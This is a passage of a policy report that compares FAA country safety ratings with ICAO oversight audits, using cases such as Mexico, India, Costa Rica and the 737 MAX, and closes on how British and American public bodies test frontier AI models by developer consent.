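After a country is downgraded, its airlines that already fly to the United States can continue their current service under closer FAA inspection, but they cannot add flights or routes. If none of the country's airlines was flying to the United States at the time of the assessment, none may start.

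The freeze makes more sense as pressure on the home government than as a safety measure. It takes future business from the country's airlines without cancelling tickets or stranding anyone. But if the FAA cannot rely on the home regulator, it is hard to see why an airline's existing 20 flights a week are acceptable and a twenty-first is not. Closer inspection partly explains this, but the GAO's findings in 1992 showed how little an inspector can learn from a parked aircraft.

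The pressure these limits create depends on an airline's plans. An airline about to open three routes to the United States loses a lot, while one that runs two daily flights there and doesn't plan to add a third may hardly notice.

Sources differ on what happens to existing code-shares. The FAA says in its programme overview that they are limited to their level at the time of the assessment. Mexico seems to have been treated more harshly. The Mexican newspaper Crónica reports that under Category 2, US airlines could not use their own codes to sell flights operated by Mexican airlines, and that Mexico's return to Category 1 allowed the airlines to re-establish their code-share agreements.

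Despite the freeze, an airline from a Category 2 country may open a new service with an aircraft it has wet-leased (hired together with its crew) from an American airline or an authorised airline from a Category 1 country. The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2000) includes this exception. It follows from the purpose of the rating, since a regulator that the FAA trusts supervises the leased aircraft and its crew.

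The rating covers only flights to and from the United States and flights that carry an American airline's code. It does not protect an American who buys a ticket from a foreign airline for a flight within that airline's home country if the flight carries no American code.

### An average against eight separate passes

ICAO reports an overall percentage, but under the FAA's 2013 policy, a country that fails to meet ICAO's standards in any one critical element is rated Category 2.

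Two invented states illustrate the difference. Each has 750 applicable ICAO questions, 400 of them in the fields the FAA assesses. In this simplified example, the FAA asks the same questions as ICAO in those fields. One state supervises its airlines properly but neglects its airports and air traffic control. The other does everything well except surveillance, so it certifies airlines but then rarely checks them.

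| | Weak airports and air traffic control | Weak surveillance of airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory answers in the FAA's fields | 400 of 400 | 325 of 400 |
| Satisfactory answers in other fields | 200 of 350 | 350 of 350 |
| ICAO score | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |
| FAA rating | Category 1 | Category 2 |

The state with the higher ICAO score fails the FAA's test because all 75 of its bad answers concern one critical element. This rule makes sense because each part of oversight depends on the others. Excellent regulations do not make up for having no one to enforce them. Similarly, first-rate staff would not make up for a testing body having no right to see an AI model before release.

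One drawback of the FAA's rule is that it gives no credit for partial success. A country with one failed element gets the same rating as a country with eight, and both stay in Category 2 until they have corrected everything. ICAO's percentage is a better guide to whether a regulator is improving and where it needs help.

The all-elements rule still appears to be in force. The FAA replaced parts of its 2013 policy in 2022, but in August 2024 it suspended the newer policy and confirmed that the 2013 statement remained active. Congress did not include the rule in the 2024 law. Under that law, the FAA "may" impose restrictions for any failing that a country leaves uncorrected, but it does not have to. The law is stricter than the 2013 statement about what counts as a failure and more flexible about the consequences.

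Neither text specifies how many bad answers it takes to fail an element. In 2022 the FAA said that a report without findings leads to Category 1 and that any findings are taken up in the final discussions. This suggests that it expects a country to close all findings, or nearly all.

This standard is demanding, but 80 of the 84 entries on the FAA's list of 18 April 2025 met it and were in Category 1. The other four were Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of Eastern Caribbean states with a joint rating. By contrast, the average ICAO score is below 70 per cent.

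Part of the gap comes from which countries the FAA assesses and how. It rates only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, carry US airlines' codes, or want to do either. Nigeria, with an ICAO score of about 91 per cent, was not on the list. The FAA also covers fewer subjects than ICAO and lets regulators correct problems before it decides. Even so, it is hard to believe that 80 regulators had all eight elements in order on the same day. Category 1 is better read as meaning that a country passed its last assessment and the FAA has not changed its finding since.

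### How the policy changed

The freeze on growth dates from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Clarification Concerning Examination of Foreign Air Carriers’ Request for Expanded Economic Authority* (1995). Airlines from countries with a "conditional" rating had been asking for new routes, and the department announced that it would not grant them until the FAA rated the home regulator acceptable. Under the three categories used at the time, airlines from Category II countries could keep their existing flights, while those from Category III countries could not use their own aircraft.

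The labels "conditional" (Category II) and "unacceptable" (Category III) suggested that Category II regulators were better. In 2000 the FAA acknowledged that this was a misunderstanding. It had normally put a country in Category II if one of its airlines already flew to the United States, and in Category III if none did, so two equally bad regulators could get different ratings. The FAA merged the two groups into a single Category 2 but continued to treat airlines that already flew to the United States differently from newcomers.

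The 2000 notice also listed five deficiencies, any one of which would put a country in Category 2: missing laws or regulations, a regulator without the expertise or resources to oversee airlines, unqualified technical staff, inadequate guidance for inspectors, and poor records or surveillance. Good results in other areas could not make up for a deficiency, a rule the FAA wrote in terms of the eight elements 13 years later. The FAA also promised to review every rating at least once every two years.

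By 2013 the FAA was worried about old ratings for countries whose airlines no longer flew to the United States and whose regulators it had little contact with. It decided to remove a country from the list after four years without flights, code-shares or significant contact. A removed country needs a full reassessment before its airlines can return.

This clean-up makes the programme's success rate harder to interpret. In its early assessments, the FAA found two-thirds of regulators deficient, and in 2022 it cited the 90 per cent of rated countries then in Category 1 as broad evidence that the programme worked. Many regulators surely improved, but the percentage also rises when Category 2 countries drop off the list. A Category 2 country with no existing flights cannot start any, so it may well drop off after four years.

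The 2022 policy was much more aggressive. As soon as the FAA told a Category 1 country that it had concerns and would reassess the country, it would freeze the country's flights and code-shares at their current level. It would also stop accepting certain approvals from the country's regulator under bilateral safety agreements. The country would thus face the main penalty of Category 2 before an assessor arrived. The FAA argued that this would protect passengers in the meantime and free the agency from outside pressure to delay. It would also remove any advantage a regulator might gain by dragging out the process, but a country whose regulator turned out to be competent would have faced restrictions based only on the FAA's concerns.

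The FAA suspended the policy in August 2024 after receiving questions about it, and invited comments on a replacement. Under the new policy, the FAA would not limit flights until it had actually downgraded a country. It would add an asterisk to the country's rating ("Category 1*") to tell the public that it was reassessing the country because of a possible problem. The asterisk would not mean that the FAA had found anything wrong, although travellers might well take it that way.

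Under the proposal, the final discussions would start at least 15 days after the regulator received the written findings. The FAA would also offer an outline for a corrective action plan, and it would remove an inactive country after two years instead of four.

*FAA PROPOSES CHANGES TO IASA PROGRAM* (2024), by the law firm Eckert Seamans, describes these changes as already adopted, despite its title. The FAA had only asked for comments, and it seems not to have issued a final version. The FAA's April 2025 list contains no asterisks. The rules in force therefore appear to be the 2013 policy and the 2024 law.

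### India: downgraded after ICAO had cleared it

India first obtained Category 1 in 1997. Its trouble began with an audit in December 2012 that raised two significant safety concerns, one about aircraft operations and one about airworthiness. ICAO almost certainly carried out the audit, because it issues findings of this type and the FAA does not. ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026), an agency report, also names ICAO, but the Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight* attributes the audit to the FAA.

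ICAO confirmed in August 2013 that India had dealt with both concerns. But the concerns had made the FAA doubt India's regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation. The FAA carried out its own assessment in September 2013, returned in December and put India in Category 2 in January 2014. The Indian government later recorded a shortage of flight operations inspectors as the main reason, according to the Hindustan Times.

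The FAA downgraded India to Category 2 five months after ICAO had accepted India's corrections. The two decisions are compatible, because a government can remove the immediate risk behind a significant safety concern in a few months but needs longer to recruit and train enough inspectors. The downgrade over India's shortage of inspectors stopped Air India and other Indian airlines from expanding in the United States until India returned to Category 1 in April 2015.

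India kept its rating in the next assessment, but the process took much longer. The FAA visited from 25 to 29 October 2021 and held reviews and final discussions in July and September 2022. It announced the result in April 2023, about 18 months after the visit.

The FAA's latest visit to India ran from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before the visit, the Indian regulator had carried out two rounds of airline inspections, concentrating on Air India and IndiGo, and planned a final round covering all airlines. Inspections shortly before an assessment are useful if they find real faults, but the FAA's assessors would need older records to judge surveillance in an ordinary month. ETV Bharat reports that the outcome will take at least a few months.

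In 2025, the year before the visit, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed soon after take-off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. The FAA might look at what the Indian regulator found at Air India before and after the crash and whether the regulator made the airline act on those findings, although it does not rate a country on its accidents.

### Mexico: 21 findings on 339 items

The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 on 25 May 2021 and restored Category 1 on 14 September 2023. According to Airways' *FAA Returns Mexico to Highest Safety Category*, the FAA had identified 12 problems, including weaknesses in the regulator's technical expertise and record-keeping. It then sent experts to Mexico several times to help. Mexico improved its aircraft inspections and its medical checks on pilots.

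The FAA was therefore both adviser and examiner, much as ICAO was in Nigeria. Under the U.S. Code, one of the FAA's tasks is also to help foreign authorities establish robust oversight. An examiner may go easy on a regulator it has just advised, but the regulator probably learns more from an adviser who knows exactly what the examiners found.

Infobae's *México confirma evaluación por parte de agencia de EEUU* (2026) describes the restoration as conditional on Mexico's promise to raise the budget of its regulator, the Federal Civil Aviation Agency (AFAC), so that the agency could carry out its surveillance. According to Infobae, the government has cut that budget every year since. If this is right, Mexico satisfied the examiners partly with a funding promise that it did not keep.

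The FAA visited again from 10 to 14 August 2026. According to Crónica's *AFAC informa que concluyó la evaluación IASA* (2026), AFAC answered every question and expected a final report within 60 days. The final report contained 21 observations on 339 items. La Razón, citing AFAC's statement, reports that they concerned outdated rules, circulars and manuals, and the need to strengthen inspection, training and staffing.

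If each observation concerns a single item, Mexico passed 318 of 339, or 93.8 per cent, which would be an excellent average. Under the 2013 rule, it could still lose Category 1 over a problem in any one critical element if the problem is serious enough and remains uncorrected. The observations seem to touch several of these elements, including regulations, technical guidance, staff qualifications and surveillance.

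In Cuarto Poder's *Mantiene México categoría 1 en seguridad aérea*, AFAC stresses that Mexico keeps Category 1. That is true for now, but the FAA planned to check the corrections in December 2026 and give its decision in February 2027. AFAC also supplied the figures and described the observations as technical and administrative, and it has an obvious interest in making them sound minor. The number of observations is a poor predictor of the decision, since Mexico lost Category 1 in 2021 over 12 problems.

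### The European list can ban an airline outright

The European Union restricts airlines more directly. Under Regulation 2111/2005, the European Commission keeps the EU Air Safety List with the help of experts from the member states. An airline in Annex A may not operate in the EU, and one in Annex B may fly there only under conditions, such as with particular aircraft. A ban stops existing flights as well as new ones, although a banned airline may still be able to use an aircraft and crew wet-leased from an airline that is not banned.

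The European Commission considers evidence of serious deficiencies at an airline and whether the airline and its regulator are able and willing to correct them. If the regulator is the problem, the Commission can ban every airline the regulator has certified. It can also exempt an airline that proves it is safe despite a weak regulator, which the FAA's country rating does not allow.

The FAA put Indonesia in Category 2 in April 2007, and the EU banned all Indonesian airlines that July. Two years later the EU lifted its ban on Garuda Indonesia, the national airline, and three others. The FAA kept the whole country in Category 2 until August 2016, so until then Garuda could not start flying its own aircraft to the United States, however much it improved. The EU lifted its ban on the last Indonesian airlines in June 2018.

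The European approach is fairer to a good airline in a badly supervised country. It also requires the Commission to gather and judge evidence on individual airlines, which is closer to the home regulator's job. Once the national airline is exempt from the ban, its government has less reason to improve the regulator for the other airlines. The FAA's rating applies equally to a country's strongest and weakest airlines, so the airline with the most influence at home has a reason to lobby for better oversight.

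### Does the rating serve American interests?

The suspicion of commercial bias is understandable. As Infobae points out, American airlines can add flights to a country in Category 2, but that country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. American airlines gain from this, and an American agency decides the rating. The foreign regulator and American officials receive the full assessment, but the public sees only the category, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the FAA treated two countries alike.

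The usual defense of the FAA's ratings is that they apply ICAO's standards, which the other government accepted by joining the Convention. The FAA publishes its checklist, and the 2024 law requires it to use methods that make assessments transparent and repeatable. A downgrade can also cost American airlines money, because they may no longer be able to sell flights operated by a partner from the downgraded country. The losses may be large where the partner carries passengers on to dozens of smaller cities.

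The ratings do not follow American alliances closely. The FAA downgraded India and Mexico, two important partners, and kept Israel in Category 2 from December 2008 to November 2012. In April 2025, China was in Category 1. The Category 2 ratings of Russia and Venezuela look political, but Bangladesh and the Eastern Caribbean states were also in Category 2. ICAO had found serious problems in India before the FAA downgraded it.

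A common standard still leaves room for judgement, and therefore for bias. In December 2015 the FAA put Thailand in Category 2, while the European Commission left all Thai airlines off its list, although both relied on ICAO's standards. The FAA was assessing the regulator and the Commission was mainly assessing the airlines, so the different outcomes do not prove that either was unfair. They do mean that a government cannot defend a restriction simply by saying that ICAO wrote the standards.

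Political or commercial motives could enter more easily when the FAA chooses whom to assess. Its 2022 list of risk factors included congressional inquiries and the Department of Transportation's administrative priorities. Under the 2024 law, it must also consult the Secretary of State. Even if every assessment were fair, the FAA could still be selective by examining one weak regulator promptly and leaving another alone for ten years.

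The FAA may also face pressure to be lenient. A downgrade annoys a friendly government and upsets American airlines with partners there. When the FAA defended the early freeze in 2022, it mentioned external pressure to delay. With 80 of 84 entries in Category 1, leniency is at least as plausible a worry as protectionism.

A proper test for bias would take countries with similar ICAO results in licensing, operations and airworthiness, and ask whether the FAA assessed or downgraded some of them more readily. The researcher would then compare how much these countries' airlines compete with American ones and how good the countries' relations with Washington are. No published study seems to have done this, so neither serious bias nor impartiality has been proven. A government that loses its rating largely has to trust that the FAA treated it impartially.

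## Whether the audits measure and improve safety

ICAO's audits could be useful in three ways. The scores might show how competent each regulator is, they might help predict which countries will have accidents, and the audits might push governments to improve. An audit can do one of these things without the others. For example, other governments can learn from an accurate audit how competent a regulator is even if that regulator never improves, and a government worried by a rather inaccurate audit may still hire inspectors.

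ICAO has plenty of data on its audit scores but much less on how they relate to accidents, so competence is the best place to start.

### Ten years of rising scores

ICAO reports that the average score of 159 states rose from 62.47 to 68.67 per cent between 2014 and 2024. All eight critical elements improved, but by very different amounts.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
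| CE-1, legislation | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| CE-2, regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| CE-3, state system and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| CE-4, qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| CE-5, guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| CE-6, licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| CE-7, surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| CE-8, resolution of safety issues | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

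The first five elements, which cover what a state sets up, gained 9.6 points on average. The last three, which cover what it then does, gained 3.7. The difference is partly that governments write rules faster than they enforce them, but the largest gain was in the qualifications and training of staff, which cost more than a new law. Legislation gained little, probably because it was already the strongest element in 2014. States seem to have built up their regulators faster than those regulators have begun to find and correct problems.

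Enforcement might lag by a few years because a regulator has to hire and train inspectors before they can inspect anything, but the average for CE-8 was lower at the end of 2021 than in 2014. It fell from 55.1 per cent in 2014 to 53.9 at the start of 2019 and had recovered only to 54.4 by the end of 2021, according to ICAO's *Report on Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results*, which covers 2019 to 2021. All of the ten-year gain therefore came in the last three years. Some of that gain may well be real, since the share of states without a working procedure for graduated penalties against airlines fell from nearly half to about 40 per cent between ICAO's two reports. However, having a procedure doesn't mean that a state uses it.

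Scores also differ widely by region, which the world average does not show. In West and Central Africa, the score for state system and functions rose from 44.3 to 71.2 per cent, while the score for resolving safety issues (CE-8) rose only from 28.5 to 35.7 per cent. In ICAO's region for North America, Central America and the Caribbean, scores fell for five of the eight elements, and the CE-8 score dropped from 64.0 to 56.6 per cent.

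A government can neglect enforcement without lowering its overall score much. Only 52 of the 790 questions in the 2020 edition concerned CE-8, which covers enforcement, so a state that failed all of them would lose about seven percentage points.

Part of the upward trend also comes from how ICAO collects the data. The average rose by 1.46 points between the start of 2019 and the end of 2021, nearly a quarter of the ten-year gain. Yet during that period the pandemic strained regulators everywhere, and ICAO suspended on-site work from March 2020 to November 2021. ICAO explains the rise by its greater use of validations in place of audits. Validations recheck only the answers that a state previously failed. After on-site work resumed, the average rose by only half a point in three years.

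### When ICAO comes back

Repeat audits are a better test because auditors can also fail answers that previously passed. ICAO compared the scores from 89 repeat audits between 2014 and 2024 with the earlier scores. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in the other 39, by an average of 15.34 points. The mean change was +4.94 points, which ICAO regards as a sign that the programme has a positive effect.

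The size of the individual changes is more informative than the mean. The score changed by at least 15 points in 47 of the 89 cases and stayed within about four points of the old score in only 16. Four states gained at least 50 points. A state's next audit is therefore likely to produce a very different score from one six years old.

One possible reason is that a regulator can change a lot in a few years, for instance if its best inspectors leave for an airline or a new law gives its inspectors powers they lacked. ICAO also cut its list of questions from 943 to 790 for audits from 2022 onward, and it does not say whether the comparison of repeat audits uses scores recalculated for the shorter list. A third possibility is that two teams of auditors judge the same evidence differently.

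A rough calculation suggests that random error in the audits is unlikely to explain all the swings. If no regulator had changed and error were the only cause, the typical error in a single audit (its standard deviation) would have to be about 17 points for more than half of the scores to move by 15 points or more. That seems too large for trained people working through the same list. With a typical error of 5 points, only about 3 per cent of scores would move that far. Many of the swings therefore probably reflect real changes, changed questions or differences in what the audits covered, with auditors' judgement adding some noise. ICAO could measure that noise by occasionally sending two teams to the same country and comparing their marks before they confer.

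ICAO's figures look more encouraging than the experts' count for 2013 to 2017, in which most audits lowered the state's score. Regulators may have improved since then, and the two counts may also use different starting points. Suppose a state scores 60 per cent in an audit, rises to 80 through validations and then gets 65 in its next audit. Its score is five points higher than at the previous audit but 15 points lower than just before the new one. The experts counted reductions in a state's score, which suggests that they compared each result with the score just before the audit, while ICAO's description of its method is ambiguous.

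### Old answers and rehearsed ones

ICAO's internal auditors examined the programme during the pandemic. They judged its procedures generally sound but did not assess the audit method itself. In *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process*, Jackson (2021) reports that 11 per cent of states had last had any ICAO audit or validation more than ten years earlier, and another 23 per cent between five and ten years earlier. She therefore questions the accuracy of their scores.

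A recent audit may not update every part of a state's score. Only 46 per cent of the audits ICAO carried out from 2016 to 2020 covered airports, and 52 per cent covered air navigation, mainly because ICAO had too few experts in these areas and too few auditors who spoke the right languages. A state's overall score could therefore combine last year's answers on airworthiness with much older ones on airports.

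Some scores were too low for a similar reason. In June 2021 states had 36,407 open corrective action plans, one for each failed question. They considered 11,097 of these complete, but ICAO had not yet confirmed the corrections. That is about 60 for each of the roughly 185 states that ICAO had audited. If about 900 questions apply to a typical state, confirming all the corrections would have raised the average score by six to seven points, about as much as it rose in ten years. States no doubt overstate what they have completed, but some had made corrections that their scores did not yet reflect.

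The scores have also become targets. Jackson found that the growing emphasis on comparing states and regions could make governments reluctant to accept an audit, which, unlike a validation, might lower their score. ICAO's regional offices have targets for raising the scores of the states they help, and in two of the three validation missions she examined, a member of the team came from the office responsible for that region. As safeguards, the team leader comes from elsewhere and headquarters makes the final decision on each answer. Still, an organization that gives its staff targets for raising scores should not let those staff take part in the scoring.

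States prepare for the audit questions. A presentation published by ICAO describes how one state in its North and Central American and Caribbean region prepared with mock audits in January and March 2024. The regional office helped review all 790 questions, and its experts and the state's officials met more than 50 times.

Preparing for the questions is legitimate, because ICAO publishes them for that purpose, and most of what it asks for is worth having. The harm comes when officials produce documents that only an auditor will use. The auditors did notice this problem, and ICAO remarks that air navigation guidance often mirrors the audit questions. ICAO adds that such guidance often leaves unclear how inspectors should file their completed checklists, so the inspections may not leave usable records either. A state can prepare a manual for an audit visit much more easily than it can prepare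 dated inspection reports from an ordinary month two years earlier.

Some of the audit questions had little to do with supervising safety. The expert review in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* recommended removing such questions, and gave as examples those on assistance to victims' families, pandemics and the environmental certification of aircraft. ICAO still reported results on family assistance for 2022 to 2024. Only 7 per cent of the states to which the family assistance requirements apply had a full system for making sure that airlines and airports have plans to help families. Governments should provide this help, but a failure to plan for it doesn't make a crash more likely.

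### Costa Rica, from 89.7 to 61.9 per cent

Costa Rica scored 89.7 per cent in 2017, far above the world average. The FAA had kept it in Category 1 since 1996, according to The Tico Times. American assessors visited in October 2018, and on 13 May 2019 the FAA (2019) lowered the country to Category 2. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Upgrades Costa Rica's Safety Assessment Rating* (2021) records its return to Category 1 on 11 February 2021. ICAO audited Costa Rica in October and November 2025 and gave it 61.9 per cent, 27.8 points less than in 2017.

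Costa Rica's high score in 2017 is consistent with its downgrade two years later. A single serious deficiency is enough for Category 2, and a state can have several and still average nearly 90 per cent. But another government would have been wrong to read the score as proof that Costa Rica supervised its airlines properly.

The later fall is harder to explain. La Nación, a Costa Rican newspaper, reports that the score for the organisation of civil aviation fell from 100 to 54.5 per cent, for legislation from 90.4 to 61.9, and for personnel licensing from 91.3 to 39.24. The organisation area has only 13 questions, some of which may not apply to Costa Rica. A score of 54.5 per cent matches 6 satisfactory answers out of 11, so each answer is worth about nine points and a few harsh marks could lower the score sharply. Licensing has 100 questions, and its score of 39.24 per cent matches 31 satisfactory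 answers out of 79, which is too low for a few strict decisions to explain.

The questions had changed as well. Torres Núñez, who heads the airport supervision unit at the Costa Rican regulator, lists 851 in *Preparation for the USOAP CMA audit of the State of Costa Rica*, 61 more than in the 2020 edition. They include 16 on the new subject of state safety programmes. Even if all 851 had applied to Costa Rica and it had failed 61 new ones, it would have scored about 67 per cent on the rest. ICAO also revised some of the older questions, but the additions alone account for only a small part of the fall.

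Costa Rica's regulator may have deteriorated after 2017, or it may never have been as good as its 2017 score. A presentation on the country's oversight project, published by ICAO, mentions a full audit in 2006 and no other before 2025. If there were no others, the 2017 score came from a more limited review, most likely a validation, and some of the satisfactory answers behind it were more than ten years old. The 2025 audit would then have corrected an error that had been growing since 2006.

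The FAA's rating was no better a guide in 2025. Costa Rica was in Category 1 on the FAA's April 2025 list. About six months later, ICAO's auditors found that the country failed most of the questions on licensing, which the FAA also assesses. Costa Rica's regulator may have declined after the FAA restored the country's rating in 2021. The rules the two bodies apply cannot explain the difference, because the FAA's is stricter than ICAO's.

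Costa Rica deserves some credit for requesting the new audit in 2023, according to the same presentation. ICAO gave a bad result to a country that had volunteered and prepared, which is reassuring about the auditors' independence. In November 2025 the transport minister and the regulator rejected the preliminary result because it was not yet final, and the regulator's deputy director resigned over it, according to Q Costa Rica (2026). When ICAO published the final score, the minister's press office told La Nación that the minister did not know about it.

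### The Boeing 737 MAX

Costa Rica's scores may have been wrong because they were old, but two Boeing 737 MAX crashes exposed a weakness that more frequent audits would not have removed. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

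The FAA, a regulator with a strong audit record, certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing made MCAS, a flight-control system, more powerful during development, and the FAA's specialists lacked full information about the final version when they approved the aircraft.

ICAO's auditors ask how a state supervises the people it authorises to do oversight work for it, which CE-7 requires it to do. According to ICAO's report for 2019 to 2021, about 40 per cent of the states that delegate such work in airworthiness had no complete documented process for supervising it. But the FAA had extensive rules for supervising Boeing's delegates. A team that spends two weeks on a country's whole aviation system could not have discovered that those delegates had misjudged MCAS, because it would have had to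 pick out one function of one new aircraft, obtain Boeing's safety analysis and understand it better than the FAA's own engineers did.

Airworthiness was the highest-scoring audit area worldwide in 2024, with an average of 82.5 per cent. But most states' scores do not measure their ability to approve a new airliner, because they do not design or build aircraft and so do not face the audit questions about it.

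The audits can identify regulators that lack the means to do their job, but they are poor at catching important mistakes by capable regulators. A public AI testing body that relies on developers' own evaluations would be in much the same position as the FAA. An auditor could confirm that the body has a procedure for reviewing those evaluations and still miss a bad evaluation.

### Scores and fatal accidents

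ICAO presents one chart as evidence that the programme has improved safety. The chart compares the number of fatal accidents in each year from 1975 to 2024 with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate between 1975 and 1999 to each year's traffic. The projected number rises as traffic grows, while the actual number falls. ICAO attributes this difference to the launch of the audits in 1999 "together with other contributing factors", such as better technology and other oversight measures.

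Choosing the lowest rate was fair, since a higher one would have made the improvement look bigger. But the projection assumes that flying would have become no safer after 1999 without the audits. If the accident rate had instead been falling by 3 per cent a year for other reasons, and had kept falling at that pace, it would have more than halved in 25 years without any audits. Airlines in that period bought newer aircraft, fitted better systems to warn pilots of high ground, and improved their training. The FAA was also already rating foreign regulators, and the EU later started banning airlines.

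ICAO also describes the number of fatal accidents as falling over the whole period from 1975, 24 years before the audits began. Yet it says it launched the programme because accidents were increasing in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Both can be true if the increase was temporary, but then some of the later fall may have been a return to the earlier trend. The note under the chart gives a source only for the figures from 1999 onwards, so a change in how people counted accidents could also have affected the figures.

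The chart's main limitation is that it combines all states into one. Finding out whether scores predict accidents would require comparing states with different scores, which is difficult because fatal accidents are so rare. Suppose a state's airlines make 100,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per million flights. The state would have one such accident every ten years on average. If better oversight halved the risk, it would have one every 20 years, and its chance of getting through a decade without a fatal accident would rise from 37 to 61 per cent. A clean record over ten years is therefore quite likely with either level of oversight, and a single crash does not prove that oversight was bad.

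Combining 150 states would produce enough accidents to study, but the states differ in more than their oversight. Rich countries can afford both good regulators and new aircraft, so their high scores would go with low accident rates even if the regulators achieved nothing. A researcher would have to compare countries with similar incomes, fleets, airports, terrain and weather. Jackson notes that ICAO also considers accident levels when it decides whom to audit. States with recent crashes may therefore have more recent and lower scores than equally weak states that haven't had one.

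Another difficulty in evaluating the FAA's ratings is that airlines restricted by a Category 2 rating may have fewer accidents simply because they fly less. A useful study would count accidents per flight and preferably analyze the routes the rating affects separately.

It is also unclear which country an accident should count against. The two 737 MAX crashes would count against Indonesia and Ethiopia whether a researcher assigned them to the airline's home state or to the country where the aircraft crashed. Neither method would connect the crashes with the score of the FAA, the American regulator that had approved the design.

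Audit scores are probably still related to safety, because a regulator with no inspectors won't catch a maintenance fault that an airline has missed. The experts' view that CE-6 to CE-8 have the closest link with safety is plausible for the same reason, but they gave no accident figures to support it. Other governments can reasonably treat a low surveillance score as a warning, but they have much less reason to think that a country scoring 80 per cent is safer to fly in than one scoring 75.

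### Whether audits cause improvement

ICAO's main evidence for the third possible benefit is that scores tend to rise from one audit to the next. But states also improve for other reasons, such as growing richer or wanting to attract tourists. ICAO also tends to select states that have done badly, so many of those it audits again have more room to rise than to fall.

ICAO suggests that accident investigation, air navigation and airports score lower than licensing, operations and airworthiness partly because it began auditing them six years later. If audits cause improvement, the areas audited later should have been catching up, but a rough comparison of ICAO's data shows that the gap widened slightly between 2014 and 2024, from 12.8 to 13.3 points. The average for the three older areas rose from 69.7 to 76.3 per cent, and the average for the three newer ones rose from 56.8 to 63.0 per cent.

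This does not prove that the audits are useless, because ICAO also examined the newer areas less often. But their late start is at most a small part of the explanation. Air navigation, one of the newer areas, gained 9.5 points in the decade, more than any of the older three, while accident investigation gained only 2.6. Investigating accidents requires an expensive independent body that a small country may need once in ten years, and an audit finding doesn't pay for it.

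The audits probably do cause some improvement, because they give a regulator a list of specific faults, a plan for correcting them and an argument to use with the finance ministry. Nigeria's recent work on its airports is the kind of result one would hope for. But states have less incentive to correct faults if ICAO takes years to recognise the work. Officials in ICAO's regional offices told Jackson that some states were frustrated that their scores had not changed after they completed their corrections, and she warned that such states might lose the motivation to continue.

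At the time, ICAO was not measuring whether its audits improved states' oversight. Its targets were to carry out eight audits, 15 validation missions and 15 off-site validations a year, and to satisfy 85 per cent of the states that gave feedback. The programme could have met all four even if oversight had got worse. Jackson recommended indicators of the programme's actual impact. ICAO accepted, and agreed to develop measures that included cancelled visits and how well states had prepared for their audits. These are useful for managing the programme, but they do not show whether a regulator has improved.

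ICAO could properly test whether its audits improve safety. When two dozen states have an equally strong claim to the dozen or so audits it carries out each year, it could choose among them by lot and compare the audited states with the others a few years later. Fatal accidents would be too rare to measure the effect, but ICAO could use the faults that European inspectors find on parked foreign aircraft. These are much more common, and the inspectors do not work for the audited state or for ICAO.

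The FAA's ratings create stronger pressure because they cost airlines business. Costa Rica needed only 21 months to regain Category 1 after its downgrade, and Mexico about 28. But the improvements may not have lasted. Costa Rica's poor licensing result came less than five years after its return to Category 1, and Mexico reportedly cut its regulator's budget every year after regaining the rating. The threat of lost flights seems to push governments to pass their next assessment, but it does much less to keep inspectors employed afterwards.

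## Which states test frontier models now, and how well

An auditor of AI testing would have far fewer governments to visit than ICAO does. Ten public testing bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in late 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India's AI Safety Institute and China's AI Safety and Development Association do not belong to the network.

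The British and American bodies need developers' consent to access new models, while the European Commission has a legal right to test.

### Testing by consent in Britain and the United States

Britain created its AI Security Institute in 2023, and it is probably the best equipped of the ten. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its staff at roughly 100, recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and reported that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and its American counterpart's at $10 million. If both British figures are right, the institute spends about £660,000 a year per employee, so much of the money presumably pays for computing power and outside research. Its staff is smaller than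 the hundreds that Stein and colleagues thought a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need.

The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. A bad result does not give the British government any obvious power to keep the model off the market. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that the institute judged to pose a serious risk of helping people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The AI minister replied that laws for particular sectors give powers where risks are serious (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). His example was the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep a risky supplier out of government contracts, but he named no power to stop a company from releasing the model to everyone else.

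Narayan promised in October 2026 to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the plans contain no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

Britain had learned a month earlier that access by consent can easily be withdrawn. In June a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with pre-release access to Mythos and Fable, two models by the American developer Anthropic, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.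 The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

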